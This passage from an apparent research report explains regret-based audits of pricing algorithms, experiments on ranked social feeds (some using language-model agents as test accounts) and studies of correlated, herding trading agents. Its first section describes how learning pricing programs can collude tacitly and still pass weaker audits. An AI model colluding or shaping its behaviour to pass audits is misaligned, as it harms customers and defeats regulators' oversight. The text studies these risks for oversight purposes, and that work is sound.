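To calculate it, the auditor assumes, for each untried price, the sales figure that is worst for the seller. Sales can't rise when the price goes up, so sales at an untried price are at most those at the nearest lower price the seller tried. If the seller tried no lower price, the auditor assumes that every customer would have bought. This method barely affects the result for the shop that skips 3.00, because the auditor assumes the shop would have sold as much at 3.00 as it did at 2.99, which overstates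 the possible gain by at most a cent per sale.

A seller that never varies its price does much worse. Suppose the list runs from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05 and the colluding seller always charges 0.60. The log has no sales data for 0.55, so the auditor assumes that all customers would have bought at that price, for a profit of 0.45 instead of 0.17. She also assumes that 0.95 would have sold as well as 0.60. That assumption alone puts the regret at 0.35 × 0.3422, or at least 0.12, whatever the seller's cost, so the seller fails. A competitive seller that always charged 0.50 would also fail. To pass, it would have to try other prices, including one so high that hardly anybody buys.

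Hartline and colleagues prove that no dependable audit can be more lenient than this, though it looks harsh. If two markets would have produced the same log and the seller has high regret in one of them, an auditor who passes the seller will sometimes pass a colluder.

The refined method also works without the logged probabilities in some cases. If a program changes its behavior slowly, the auditor can instead use the share of rounds in which it posted each price over a recent period. She would still have to show that the program changes slowly, and the method does not yet include a test for that.

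### Why one best price is too weak a comparison

A simpler audit would compare the seller's profit with what it would have earned by charging the best single price throughout. The shortfall is the seller's best-in-hindsight regret, which many standard learning programs keep low. The 2024 paper shows how a seller with inside knowledge could collude and still pass this audit.

Suppose the first seller can recognise customers who value both products at 0.50 or less. It charges them 0.30 and charges everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. It makes 0.020 per customer from the first group and 0.158 from the second, or 0.178 in total. The best single price, 0.521, would bring in 0.177. Compared with that price, the seller has no regret, because its gain from recognising the low-value customers hides its loss from not undercutting its rival. Calibrated regret reveals this loss, since the seller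 would earn 0.013 more if it replaced 0.66 with 0.60 and kept the 0.30 price.

In 2025 Hartline and colleagues showed that the simpler audit can fail even if nobody has inside knowledge. They consider programs that rarely post a price when another has clearly higher total past earnings. Several common learning methods behave this way. They construct a market in which a rival can lead any such program to charge more than the competitive price in a constant share of rounds. Both sellers earn more than they would in any competitive outcome, and both have no best-in-hindsight regret, so they would pass the simpler audit.

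If two sellers both keep their calibrated regret low, their prices approach a competitive outcome. But Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found in 2024 that a rival can manipulate a seller with low calibrated regret into charging high prices. That rival would fail the audit, so a regulator has to audit every firm in the market, not just the one that attracted a complaint.

### Costs that only the seller knows

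The colluding seller in the table would pass if the regulator thought that its cost might be 0.258. Hartline and colleagues used simulations to test whether learning programs end up in this position. They ran two simple Q-learning programs against each other for a million rounds, with true costs of 0.10 and 0.20, and repeated this 100 times. The programs mostly settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65. The audit estimated the first seller's regret at about 0.012 using its true cost, but at only 0.003 using an assumed cost of 0.30. With a threshold of 0.006, a regulator who knew the cost would have caught the seller, but one who accepted costs up to 0.30 would have passed it.

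The programs had the correct costs, so nobody lied. Their high prices happened to look like those of a less efficient firm. The simulation also confirms how far the theorem is from practice. The comparison with 0.006 leaves out the error margin, which would be about 150 at 95% confidence for a million rounds of this market, even though no price was above 0.95.

The paper applies a different doctrine of American competition law to each part of the problem. A duty to pass the audit would be a per se rule, under which failing is a violation whatever the effect on the market. Deciding which costs are believable would fall under the rule of reason, which requires a closer look at the firm and its industry. The paper also suggests that suppliers of pricing software could log the costs their customers enter. These logs would help in auditing honest sellers' programs, but a firm that wanted to collude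 could enter a false cost.

Trading would be harder to audit in this way. In the earlier example, each of the two traders that held back to 30 shares has regret, because 45 shares would have earned it more. But 30 shares would have been its best order if it had expected the asset to be worth only $0.90 more than its price, instead of $1.20. A trader's forecast takes the place of the seller's cost, but the audit assumes that the cost stays the same, and a forecast can change with every order. The auditor would therefore need a record of the forecasts too.

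### A pass covers only what happened

Hartline and colleagues remark that the audit is a test of outcomes, not of the algorithm. Suppose a seller flips a coin to decide whether to run a collusive program or a competitive one, and it lands on the competitive one. The seller passes, and Hartline and colleagues would let it pass even if the auditor knew about the coin. They also prove that an auditor can't determine the average regret over both sides of the coin from the log alone, because the log contains only the prices of the program that ran.

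A program that changes its prices in response to its rivals may compete for months and pass an audit, then start colluding when a new competitor arrives. The 2024 paper therefore suggests requiring programs to pass continually, although it leaves open how to run the audit without fixing its length in advance.

### The covariance test

Aldridge (2026), in *Evaluating AI Investment Strategies*, proposes an audit for trading and investment programs that would need much less computation. The work is a preprint by a single author. In each period t a program faces costs c_t and makes a decision z_t, such as how much of each asset to buy, and pays c_t · z_t. Its regret is the amount by which its expected payments exceed those of the decision that is best for the average costs. Aldridge's central claim is

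total regret = Cov(c₁, z₁) + Cov(c₂, z₂) + … + Cov(c_T, z_T)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the program tends to buy more when the cost is higher. With several assets, the covariances of the matching costs and decisions are added together.

The derivation takes two lines. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so the program's expected payment in one period is

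average cost × average decision + Cov(c, z)

The benchmark is the average cost times the best decision. If the program's average decision equals the best decision, the average cost times the average decision cancels with the benchmark, leaving only the covariance between costs and decisions. The result also requires each period's costs to be drawn independently from the same distribution.

The condition on the average decision assumes most of what an auditor wants to find out. Suppose a program has to buy one share a day and chooses what fraction to buy in the morning. Buying in the morning costs $3 more than buying in the afternoon on half of the days and $1 less on the other half, so on average it costs $1 more. The best fixed decision is to buy nothing in the morning. Here are three programs that all buy half their shares in the morning on average:

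| Program | Covariance | Average cost × (average decision − best decision) | True regret per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always buys half in the morning | 0 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Buys in the morning only when it is dearer | $1.00 | $0.50 | $1.50 |
| Buys in the morning only when it is cheaper | −$1.00 | $0.50 | −$0.50 |

The first program wastes 50 cents a day, but its covariance is zero because it never reacts to anything. (The third has negative regret because it sees the day's cost before it decides, and the benchmark doesn't use that information.)

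None of the three satisfies Aldridge's condition. To satisfy it, a program would have to buy nothing in the morning on average, and since it can't buy less than nothing, it would have to buy nothing every morning. Its covariance and regret would then both be zero. The same holds whenever one decision is uniquely best for the average costs. A program whose average decision is that one must have made it every time, because any departure would have raised its average payment. The simple identity can therefore detect regret only where several decisions tie for best. Aldridge's theorem is stated for any policy that reacts only to the current situation, but its proof introduces the condition halfway through.

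Aldridge also gives a more general formula, which adds the third column of the table to the covariance and is correct for all three programs. But to use it, the auditor has to know the best decision, and if she knew that, she could calculate the regret directly. The proposed method for estimating the extra term also requires the program's decisions on resampled costs, and the log contains only its decisions on real costs. Someone would have to run the program again, which gives up the advantage of leaving it closed.

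The preprint's data test doesn't show whether the method would work on a trading program, because it uses no program's logged decisions. It uses about 21 million daily returns on American shares from 2016 to 2025. Aldridge finds that a share that rose one day was slightly more likely to do worse the next, and that betting against the previous day's move beat following it in seven of the ten years. The preprint also compares the covariance with a "true regret". The two figures mostly agree within 5%, but this is no evidence for the method, because both come from formulas applied to the returns. For 21 trading days in 2016, for example, the covariance is 21 times the variance of daily returns, 21 × 3.86² = 313.

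The formula for the proposed confidence interval is also wrong. It divides by √T, but Aldridge's own limit theorem implies that the uncertainty of the total grows with √T. An auditor who applied the formula to a year of 252 trading days would report an interval 252 times too narrow.

The covariance could still serve as an easily computed warning signal. If a broker's program starts to buy more whenever prices are temporarily high, the covariance will rise, and the broker's staff can find out why. But they can learn little from it about whether the program's usual decisions are good.

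Both audits need more than results. Aldridge describes the decisions of hedge funds and automated advisers as observable, but a fund's investors usually see its returns and not its daily holdings, and they can't calculate a covariance from returns. The pricing audit needs the probabilities as well as a complete list of posted prices, because the probabilities determine how much weight a rare price deserves. A firm would have to record these figures as it trades, and in most cases only a legal duty to keep logs would give an outside auditor access to them.

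## Measuring what a ranked feed does to its users

The pricing audit can estimate a seller's missed profit from its sales, but a feed has no such figure. The man who watched the knee videos may have become better informed, more anxious about his operation or simply short of sleep, and the platform's logs show none of this. An overseer who wants to know whether the ranking was responsible has to compare him with himself on another feed:

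effect on user i = Yᵢ(ranked feed) − Yᵢ(baseline feed)

Y is the outcome she cares about, such as hours of sleep or a survey answer. The man saw only one of the two feeds, so one of the two terms is always missing.

Comparing people who use different feeds isn't enough to measure the effect of ranking, because people choose their feeds. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that users of X (formerly Twitter) who had chosen the chronological feed were older, more often white and more likely to have gone to college than users of the ranked feed. If such people have different political views whatever they read, someone who simply compared the two groups would wrongly attribute the difference to the ranking.

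The usual solution is to assign feeds at random. Two large random groups are alike on average in everything but the feed, so the difference between their average outcomes estimates the feed's average effect. This difference doesn't show which users were affected, and it can be zero even when the feed affects some users in one direction and others in the opposite direction.

A researcher can load both feeds for the same person at the same moment and compare the posts. Evidence about what a feed contains is therefore much firmer than evidence about how it affects people.

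### Choosing the baseline

Most studies compare the ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Several platforms offer such a feed, and EU law requires the largest to offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling. But a chronological feed isn't neutral, because it favours accounts that post often, and users may have discovered some of the accounts they follow through the ranked feed.

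*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's ranking with two baselines. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users. Each user's browser collected the first ten tweets of their ranked feed while an overlay hid the tweets. The researchers also retrieved the ten newest tweets from the accounts each user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without labels showing which feed each came from.

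The ranked tweets expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. A standard deviation here is the typical spread of ratings in the chronological feed. Readers also felt worse about their opponents after reading the ranked tweets, by 0.17 standard deviations.

The second baseline was a feed ranked by stated preferences. The researchers re-sorted each person's roughly twenty tweets by whether that person wanted to see more like them, and kept the top ten. The platform's ranked feed was also angrier and more partisan than this baseline. The stated-preference feed was milder mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A platform that ranked by stated preferences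 might therefore make its users less angry but their feeds more one-sided.

The study's results only partly support the common defence that ranking gives people what they want. Participants rated the ranked tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones overall, but among political tweets they rated the ranked ones 0.18 standard deviations lower. The stated-preference results are less certain than the comparison with the chronological feed, because a real platform could choose from far more than twenty tweets.

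Researchers can also test the effect of having no feed at all by having people deactivate their accounts. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation. In another, during the 2020 election, leaving reduced participants' self-reported net votes for Trump, though the effect missed the researchers' own threshold for significance. Deactivation also removes friends' posts, advertisements and the time spent scrolling, so it measures the effect of the whole platform, and an overseer can't use it to judge the ranking separately.

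### Feeds that users donate

Milli and colleagues used data donation, in which users let researchers copy what the platform shows them. Gauthier and colleagues used the same method for part of their study. Several hundred participants ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts under each of X's two feed settings in 2023, collecting 268,532 posts per setting.

Posts from news organisations made up 26.7% of the chronological feed but 11.3% of the ranked one. The ranked feed had larger shares of posts from political activists (27.3%, compared with 21.5%), conservative posts (17.1%, compared with 14.6%) and liberal posts (33.0%, compared with 32.0%).

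Donated feeds come from users with real histories, so they are realistic but hard to interpret. If a man's ranked feed is full of hostile posts, the platform may have learned that he likes them, or he may have started reading them because the platform kept showing them. Donors also have to install software on a desktop computer, and many people use platforms only on their phones. In the study by Milli and colleagues, 53% of participants were under 35, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a 2020 national survey.

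### AI agents as test users

A black-box audit tests a system through its inputs and outputs, without access to its code. Researchers can audit a ranked feed this way using test accounts, whose behavior they can choose before the platform influences it. Older test accounts mostly watched passively or followed a script, such as liking every post with a certain keyword. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) replaced the script with a language model in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*.

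The researchers wrote 14 personas based on American census data and a survey of political types. They gave each persona 80 accounts on X and ran all 1,120 from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting on the day of the presidential election. Each account browsed eight times a day for about ten minutes, half the time on the ranked "For You" feed and half on the chronological "Following" feed. GPT-4o read the text of each post along with a description of the persona, then liked the post, followed its author, opened the replies or moved on. The accounts never posted anything. Together they recorded more than 200,000 post views.

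For each kind of post, the researchers calculated

amplification = (share in ranked feed / share in chronological feed − 1) × 100%

| Kind of post | Share in chronological feed | Amplification (95% interval) | Implied share in ranked feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% (9.1 to 19.8) | 43.4% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% (15.8 to 31.9) | 18.4% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% (−14.6 to 2.1) | 6.1% |
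| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% (14.4 to 69.7) | 5.4% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% (23.7 to 41.6) | 18.5% |

The last column puts the largest percentage in perspective. An amplification of 39% for toxic posts means about three more in every 200.

The averages also hide large differences between personas. Ranking increased toxic posts by 80% for left-leaning accounts but had no clear effect on the number of toxic posts for right-leaning accounts. It increased right-leaning posts by more than 20% for both groups, and reduced left-leaning posts by 17% for right-leaning accounts. Left-leaning accounts did not receive more left-leaning posts, which they should have if X had simply matched posts to each user's politics.

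The researchers also tested whether the platform treats people differently based on their apparent demographics. Of each persona's 80 accounts, 20 had a profile that matched the persona. The other 60, in groups of 20, followed the same behavior instructions but had a different apparent age, gender or location. An experiment with human volunteers can't isolate the effect of the profile in this way, because a 25-year-old and a 55-year-old also differ in many other ways.

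On average across personas, the profile made almost no difference. Only two of 18 effects were significant at the 5% level, and neither survived correction for multiple tests. For individual personas, 26 of 252 effects were significant, about twice the roughly 13 expected by chance, and joint tests also rejected the hypothesis that profiles never matter. The platform probably does react to profiles, but in different directions for different users. The researchers call this part exploratory, and with only 20 accounts per group, no single effect is reliable. Even so, an overseer looking for discrimination should not rely on averages alone.

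The main weakness is the baseline, because each agent began by choosing accounts to follow from X's suggestions, so X helped to fill the chronological feed as well. The accounts were also new, and the instructions pushed them to react to at least one post in five, which may be more than many people do. The intervals in the table come from resampling 14 personas, and the split by political leaning rests on even fewer. Still, Gauthier and colleagues found a similar tilt in feeds donated by real people a year earlier, and the two results together are better evidence than either alone. In the donated feeds, conservative posts were 20% more common in the ranked feed and liberal posts were 3% more common.

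To measure how a ranked feed affects people, researchers need human participants and a way to change what they see. Test accounts can't measure effects on things like sleep or opinions because they have neither.

### Experiments run with the platform

The platform can measure these effects most easily, because it can change the feeds of millions of accounts without asking users to install anything. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021), a study by Twitter's own researchers, used a control group of nearly two million daily active accounts that the company had kept on a chronological feed. In six of the seven countries studied, ranking increased the reach of the mainstream right's legislators more than that of the mainstream left's. Politicians on one side may write posts that attract more reactions, and a program that predicts reactions would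 then promote them, so the result doesn't show that anyone at Twitter favoured the right. The experiment measured reach, not what readers thought afterwards.

During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, measured users' opinions. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved a random sample of consenting users to a chronological feed for three months and left the others on the ranked one. Each platform's sample had more than 20,000 people. Users on the chronological feed spent less time on the platform and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but the researchers found no significant effect on polarisation or political attitudes. According to the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, related experiments that reduced posts from like-minded sources or removed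 reshared posts didn't change attitudes either.

### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

Around the start of November 2020, in the middle of the experiment, Meta began making 63 temporary "break glass" changes to Facebook's ranking, according to a statement by University College Dublin. The changes were meant to make untrustworthy election news less visible. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that these changes reduced misinformation in the control group, which used the ranked feed, and objected that Guess and colleagues had not accounted for this.

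As a hypothetical example, suppose untrustworthy sources make up 3% of the chronological feed and 3% of the ranked feed in an ordinary month, but only 2% of the ranked feed under emergency measures. An experiment during the emergency would find that the share from untrustworthy sources is 50% higher in the chronological feed than in the ranked feed. Readers might conclude that Facebook's ranking protects users from misinformation, although the ordinary ranking does not.

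According to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, a reposted press report, an editor at *Science*, which had published the study, saw no need for a correction but was concerned about how people would cite it before the next election. Meta responded that it had been open with the researchers about its actions during the study. Both Meta and the academics said the company had no control over the paper's conclusions.

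That reply addresses the suspicion of interference but not the criticism of the control group, which is correct. The random assignment was still sound, so the experiment correctly measured the difference between a chronological feed and the ranking Facebook was using that autumn. It can't show how a chronological feed would have compared with the ordinary ranking. The criticism is strongest for the result on untrustworthy content and weaker for the finding on attitudes, although milder ranking could have made a real effect on attitudes smaller and harder to detect.

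The same project led to a second argument. González-Bailón and colleagues used its data on news links to claim that Facebook's ranking increases ideological segregation. *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), a letter in *Science*, replied that the evidence pointed to no overall increase in partisan segregation, at least for that sample and period. Access to a platform's data doesn't settle how to interpret it. Researchers also depend on the platform's goodwill or on the law to get that access.

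### How many people an experiment needs

Researchers who work without the platform have to recruit and pay their participants, so they need to know how many are enough. Suppose 10% of people on a chronological feed sleep badly, and a researcher wants to be able to detect an increase to 12% on a ranked feed. She accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the increase if it is real. The number of people in each group is

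n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With her numbers,

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1056) / 0.0004 ≈ 3,800

so she needs about 7,600 people who stay until the end. Detecting an increase of one percentage point would take about 14,700 in each group, because the difference is squared in the denominator. If 15% of the people she assigns to the ranked feed ignore the instruction, the average increase in that group shrinks to 1.7 points and she needs more than 5,200 in each.

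Suppose she can recruit only 600 people per group. Her chance of detecting the two-point increase falls to about 20%. If she gets a significant result, her estimate must be at least 3.5 points, because a smaller one would not be significant. Small experiments therefore often miss real effects and exaggerate the ones they find. Asking people the same question before and after the experiment helps, because it accounts for some of the differences between them that the feed didn't cause.

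### Reordering the feed from the browser

A browser extension can change a feed after the platform sends it and before the user sees it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, used this approach to keep participants on X's ranked feed for one week and its chronological feed for another. The ranked feed contained less news, but the news was of higher quality. The participants' attitudes changed less than their behavior did.

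An extension can also test a ranking that the platform doesn't offer. Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, first tried the idea on a fixed feed in an online experiment. A language model moved posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes further down. People who read this feed scored 69.3 on a measure of partisan animosity, compared with 74.8 for people who read a feed sorted by engagement. Both groups spent about the same amount of time on their feeds.

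In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) then tested the idea on live X feeds during the 2024 election campaign. Their browser extension sent each batch of posts to a server, where a language model scored the political ones on eight features, such as partisan animosity and support for political violence. Posts with at least four features counted as hostile. In one experiment, the extension moved these posts far down the feed, which cut participants' exposure to them by 91%. In the other, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23%. The control groups used the same extension but saw posts in X's own order.

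The study lasted ten days, and 1,256 people completed it. The first three days were a comparison period with no changes. Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| Experiment | People | Change in warmth (95% interval) | Change in anger while scrolling, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | 727 | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −5.1 |
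| More hostile posts | 529 | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) | +5.1 |

The researchers say the change in warmth was about as large as three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. The effect on anger had disappeared by the final survey. Most participants noticed nothing unusual, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

The sizes of these effects are less certain than they look. The researchers calculated from a 70-person pilot that they would have 95% power to detect changes of 2 and 2.5 degrees. But the interval in the first row implies a standard error of about one degree, which gives only about a 50% chance of detecting a 2-degree change. The true effects could easily be smaller than the estimates. The evidence that the effects exist is stronger, because two separate groups moved in the predicted directions.

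The experiment shows what a platform could change, but because its baseline was X's own ranking, it doesn't show whether that ranking makes people more hostile than a chronological feed would. The method works only where an extension can intercept the feed, so participants had to use X in a desktop browser rather than a phone app. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), from the same team, is a practical guide for researchers who want to run similar experiments.

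### Switching the ranking on and off

X lets its users choose between a chronological feed and a ranked one, so Gauthier and colleagues could change the feeds without X's help or an extension. In the summer of 2023 they paid participants to stay on a randomly assigned setting for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey. Of these, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed before the experiment and 3,759 the ranked one. The researchers could therefore compare the effect of switching the ranking on with the effect of switching it off.

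Switching on the ranked feed moved users' opinions to the right. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. On an index of all the questions about policies and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party didn't change.

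Switching the ranking off barely changed the index. The estimated effect was +0.02, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. Reversing the effect of switching it on would have moved the index by −0.12, which is outside that interval, so the difference in size between the two effects is unlikely to be chance.

The accounts people followed may explain this. Those who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, and they would have kept seeing these activists' posts in a chronological feed because turning off the ranking doesn't undo follows. At the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the ranked feed contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed on the chronological feed.

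Another possible explanation is that the two effects come from different kinds of people, since using the chronological feed takes a deliberate choice. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics and found the same pattern, but they can't adjust for traits they didn't measure, such as a desire for control.

The effect of switching on is also imprecise, because it rests on about 600 people per group. For the question about the Trump investigations, the confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 10.2 percentage points, and an estimate below 4.7 would not have been significant. Most participants reported their own compliance, and 85% said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed. The direction of the effect is believable, particularly because the activists' posts provide a mechanism, but the true effect may well be smaller.

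### Why the results differ

These experiments disagree less than their headlines suggest, because switching the ranking off had no detectable effect on political attitudes on either X or Meta's platforms. Gauthier and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the Meta results: if the ranking had already shaped people's networks or opinions, a few months on a chronological feed could easily fail to reverse that. This is plausible, but nobody has run the matching experiment on Facebook by switching the ranking on for people who weren't using it.

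The outcomes differ too. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions about current issues may shift within weeks while party identities take much longer. Milli and colleagues asked for reactions immediately after each tweet, when an effect should be largest, and Guess and colleagues asked up to three months after the change. Piccardi and colleagues found an effect on feelings towards the other party after a week, but they had removed nearly all the posts most likely to cause hostility. Moving to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out.

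Platforms also keep changing. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) describes one such change. An estimate from 2020 may no longer apply to the feed of 2026, even if the experiment behind it was perfect.

None of the experiments on individual users can measure spillovers between them. Suppose a user's anger, in points, is

10 + 4 × (1 if her own feed is ranked) + 6 × (share of other users with ranked feeds)

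People may write angrier posts when ranking rewards them, and everyone reads those posts. If a researcher moves 1% of users to a chronological feed, their anger might fall from 20 points to about 16 while the other 99% stay near 20, so she would report an effect of 4 points. If moving everyone would lower anger to 10, her experiment has missed 60% of the effect, because the people in the chronological group were still reading posts written for the ranked feed. Spillovers can also make an experiment overstate an effect. A ranking may help one user's post by displacing another's, and that advantage disappears when everyone has it.

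To measure spillovers, a platform would have to change the feeds of whole communities or countries and compare them, which leaves far fewer independent units than an experiment on individuals. Simulation is easier. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (October 2026) estimates what would happen if every user moved to a chronological feed. Estimated engagement fell by an average of 1.5 retweets per user, and Gauthier and colleagues also found a drop. But it rose in about a third of the months, so an experiment lasting a few weeks could find the opposite of the long-run average because of when it took place. As with a simulated rerun of the 2010 crash, the result depends on the reactions the researchers assumed.

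## Harm from many agents acting alike

Trading agents affect each other through prices, much as users of a feed do through posts. An agent can stay within its limits and have a sensible reason for every order, yet still contribute to a crash because many others are sending similar orders at the same time. This can happen without an agreement between agents or the learned punishments of tacit collusion. According to Business Quarter, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in November 2026 that widespread use of agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments and leave firms and regulators less time to respond, even if each system worked as intended.

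### How correlation adds up

Suppose N agents each send one order a minute, counted as positive for buying and negative for selling. Each agent's orders average zero and have a variance of σ². The correlation between any two agents is ρ, which is 0 if their orders are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the sum of all orders consists of N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average order:

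σ² [1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ]

With 1,000 agents and ρ = 0, purchases and sales largely cancel, and the standard deviation of the average order is 0.032σ. With ρ = 0.2 it is 0.448σ, about 14 times larger. If a typical order is 100 shares, the agents' combined net order is about 3,200 shares in the first case and 45,000 in the second. Adding more agents hardly reduces the standard deviation, because the variance of the average can't fall below ρσ². The average of 1,000 agents with a correlation of 0.2 varies as much as the average of about five independent ones.

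Each agent's own record has the same average order and variance in both cases, so a supervisor who examined the 1,000 firms one at a time would approve all of them either way. Tighter limits on each firm would reduce the combined order only in proportion. To bring it back to 3,200 shares, every agent would have to trade about 7 shares instead of 100.

Comparing firms in pairs is not much better. Even a correlation of 0.01 between each pair of 1,000 agents would make their combined order 3.3 times as large as if they acted independently. A supervisor would need about 78,000 minutes of records, or 200 trading days, to have an 80% chance of detecting that correlation between two firms. If she added up the orders of all 1,000 agents, the variance of the total would be 11 times what independence predicts, and she could detect this with an hour of records, assuming that orders in one minute are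 unrelated to those in the next. She would still have to find out why the agents were moving together and whether it did any harm.

### Following other people's trades

One possible reason is herding, in which traders ignore their own information and copy other traders. Hansen and Lee (2025), two Federal Reserve economists, tested language models for herding in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino ran with 32 financial professionals in 2009, replacing the people with agents based on four models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon.

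In the experiment, news has made an asset worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each trader gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time and sees the price and all earlier trades. One trader acts per round, and a market maker then adjusts the price. In one version, everyone knows that there has been news, the price fully reflects earlier trades, and following one's own signal is always best. In the other, there is news only 15% of the time and the market maker doesn't know whether there has been any, so the price reacts too slowly and copying others can be profitable.

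| Version | Who decided | Followed own signal | Herded |
|---|---|---|---|
| News certain | Professionals | 45.7% | 4.9% |
| News certain | Language models | 61.0% | 0% |
| News uncertain | Professionals | 50.9% | 6.2% |
| News uncertain | Language models | 97.4% | 0% |
| News uncertain | Language models with guidance on profit | 18.7% | 47.4% |

In the remaining decisions, traders mostly stayed out of the market for at least one of the signals or traded against the crowd.

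The models avoided herding partly because they did not take earlier trades into account. In one round, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was shown four purchases and one sale, with the price at 62. It valued the asset at 70 on average after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, as if nobody had traded yet. But an informed trader knows that there has been news and that most other traders are informed too, so each extra purchase should multiply the odds that the asset is worth 100 by about 2.26. Three more purchases than sales raise the odds from 1 to about 11.5. A bad signal then reduces them to 4.9, which makes the asset worth 83 on average, so buying at 62 was the better choice whatever the signal.

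When Hansen and Lee added guidance on making the most profitable decision, the models herded in nearly half of all cases, and only when herding was profitable. Their average expected profit rose from 3.80 to 14.95. The agents' own trades probably caused part of this increase, because a run of purchases gives later agents more chances to profit by following it. A trading firm would want a profitable model, and Hansen and Lee regard the guidance as a stand-in for the tuning that firms would probably do, so the last row of the table is a better guide to commercial use than the zeros above it.

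The professionals rarely herded either, so the gap between people and untuned models is only about five or six percentage points. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025. They also shared an odd weakness with people. When red meant good news and green meant bad, the agents followed their signals only 51% of the time, compared with 99% with the usual colours, and a quarter of their decisions were plain errors. If many firms used models with this weakness, one confusing data display could send them all in the wrong direction.

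### Reasoning alike about the same news

Traders can move together without copying anyone. Suppose 1,000 agents each act on information that is right 70% of the time. If they all have separate sources, about 700 trade in the right direction, so the market nearly always moves the right way. If they all read the same article and interpret it the same way, all 1,000 are wrong together 30% of the time, even though each agent is as accurate as before. Hansen and Lee gave every trader a separate signal, so their experiment couldn't detect this problem.

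Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured how similarly seven language models trade. They gave the models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' views. They estimated how each model's orders responded to the gap and removed that part, since buying an underpriced asset helps correct its price. They then correlated what was left between every pair of models. This remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model. Averaging over any number of models could not reduce the variance below 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.5.

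The correlation was higher for pairs of models that scored better on general tests of ability. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, and Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more companies would not address the main cause. That conclusion goes too far, because only three of the 21 pairs came from the same company, too few to rule out an effect. The pairs were drawn from seven of the eight models they list, two each from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each model appears in six pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and the link with ability is less certain than its t-statistics of about 4 and 5 suggest. Weaker models may also have correlated less simply because their answers were more erratic.

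Evidence from outside finance partly supports the link. Ross and colleagues cite two findings. Goel and others found that models agree more on wrong answers as they become more capable, and Kim and others found about 60% agreement on wrong answers among more than 350 models. But Kim and others attribute the agreement to shared architectures, which would make the choice of model matter after all.

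Training on people's preferences can also make models more alike. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents bet on questions and tended to be wrong together on the hard ones. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) reports that ten forecasters tuned this way are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. By the formula above, that corresponds to a correlation of nearly 0.7.

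### When agreement helps and when it hurts

An overseer can't tell from a correlation whether the agents are right. Ross and colleagues therefore simulated a market for one asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders bought and sold at random, and the rest were copies of one language model. The price moved in proportion to the average order, so any agreement among the agents directly affected the price.

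When the agents had accurate information about the asset's value, the price stayed closer to the true value as they replaced random traders. With only agents trading, the average error was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The ranking depended on how much each model traded when the price differed from the true value, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most cautious.

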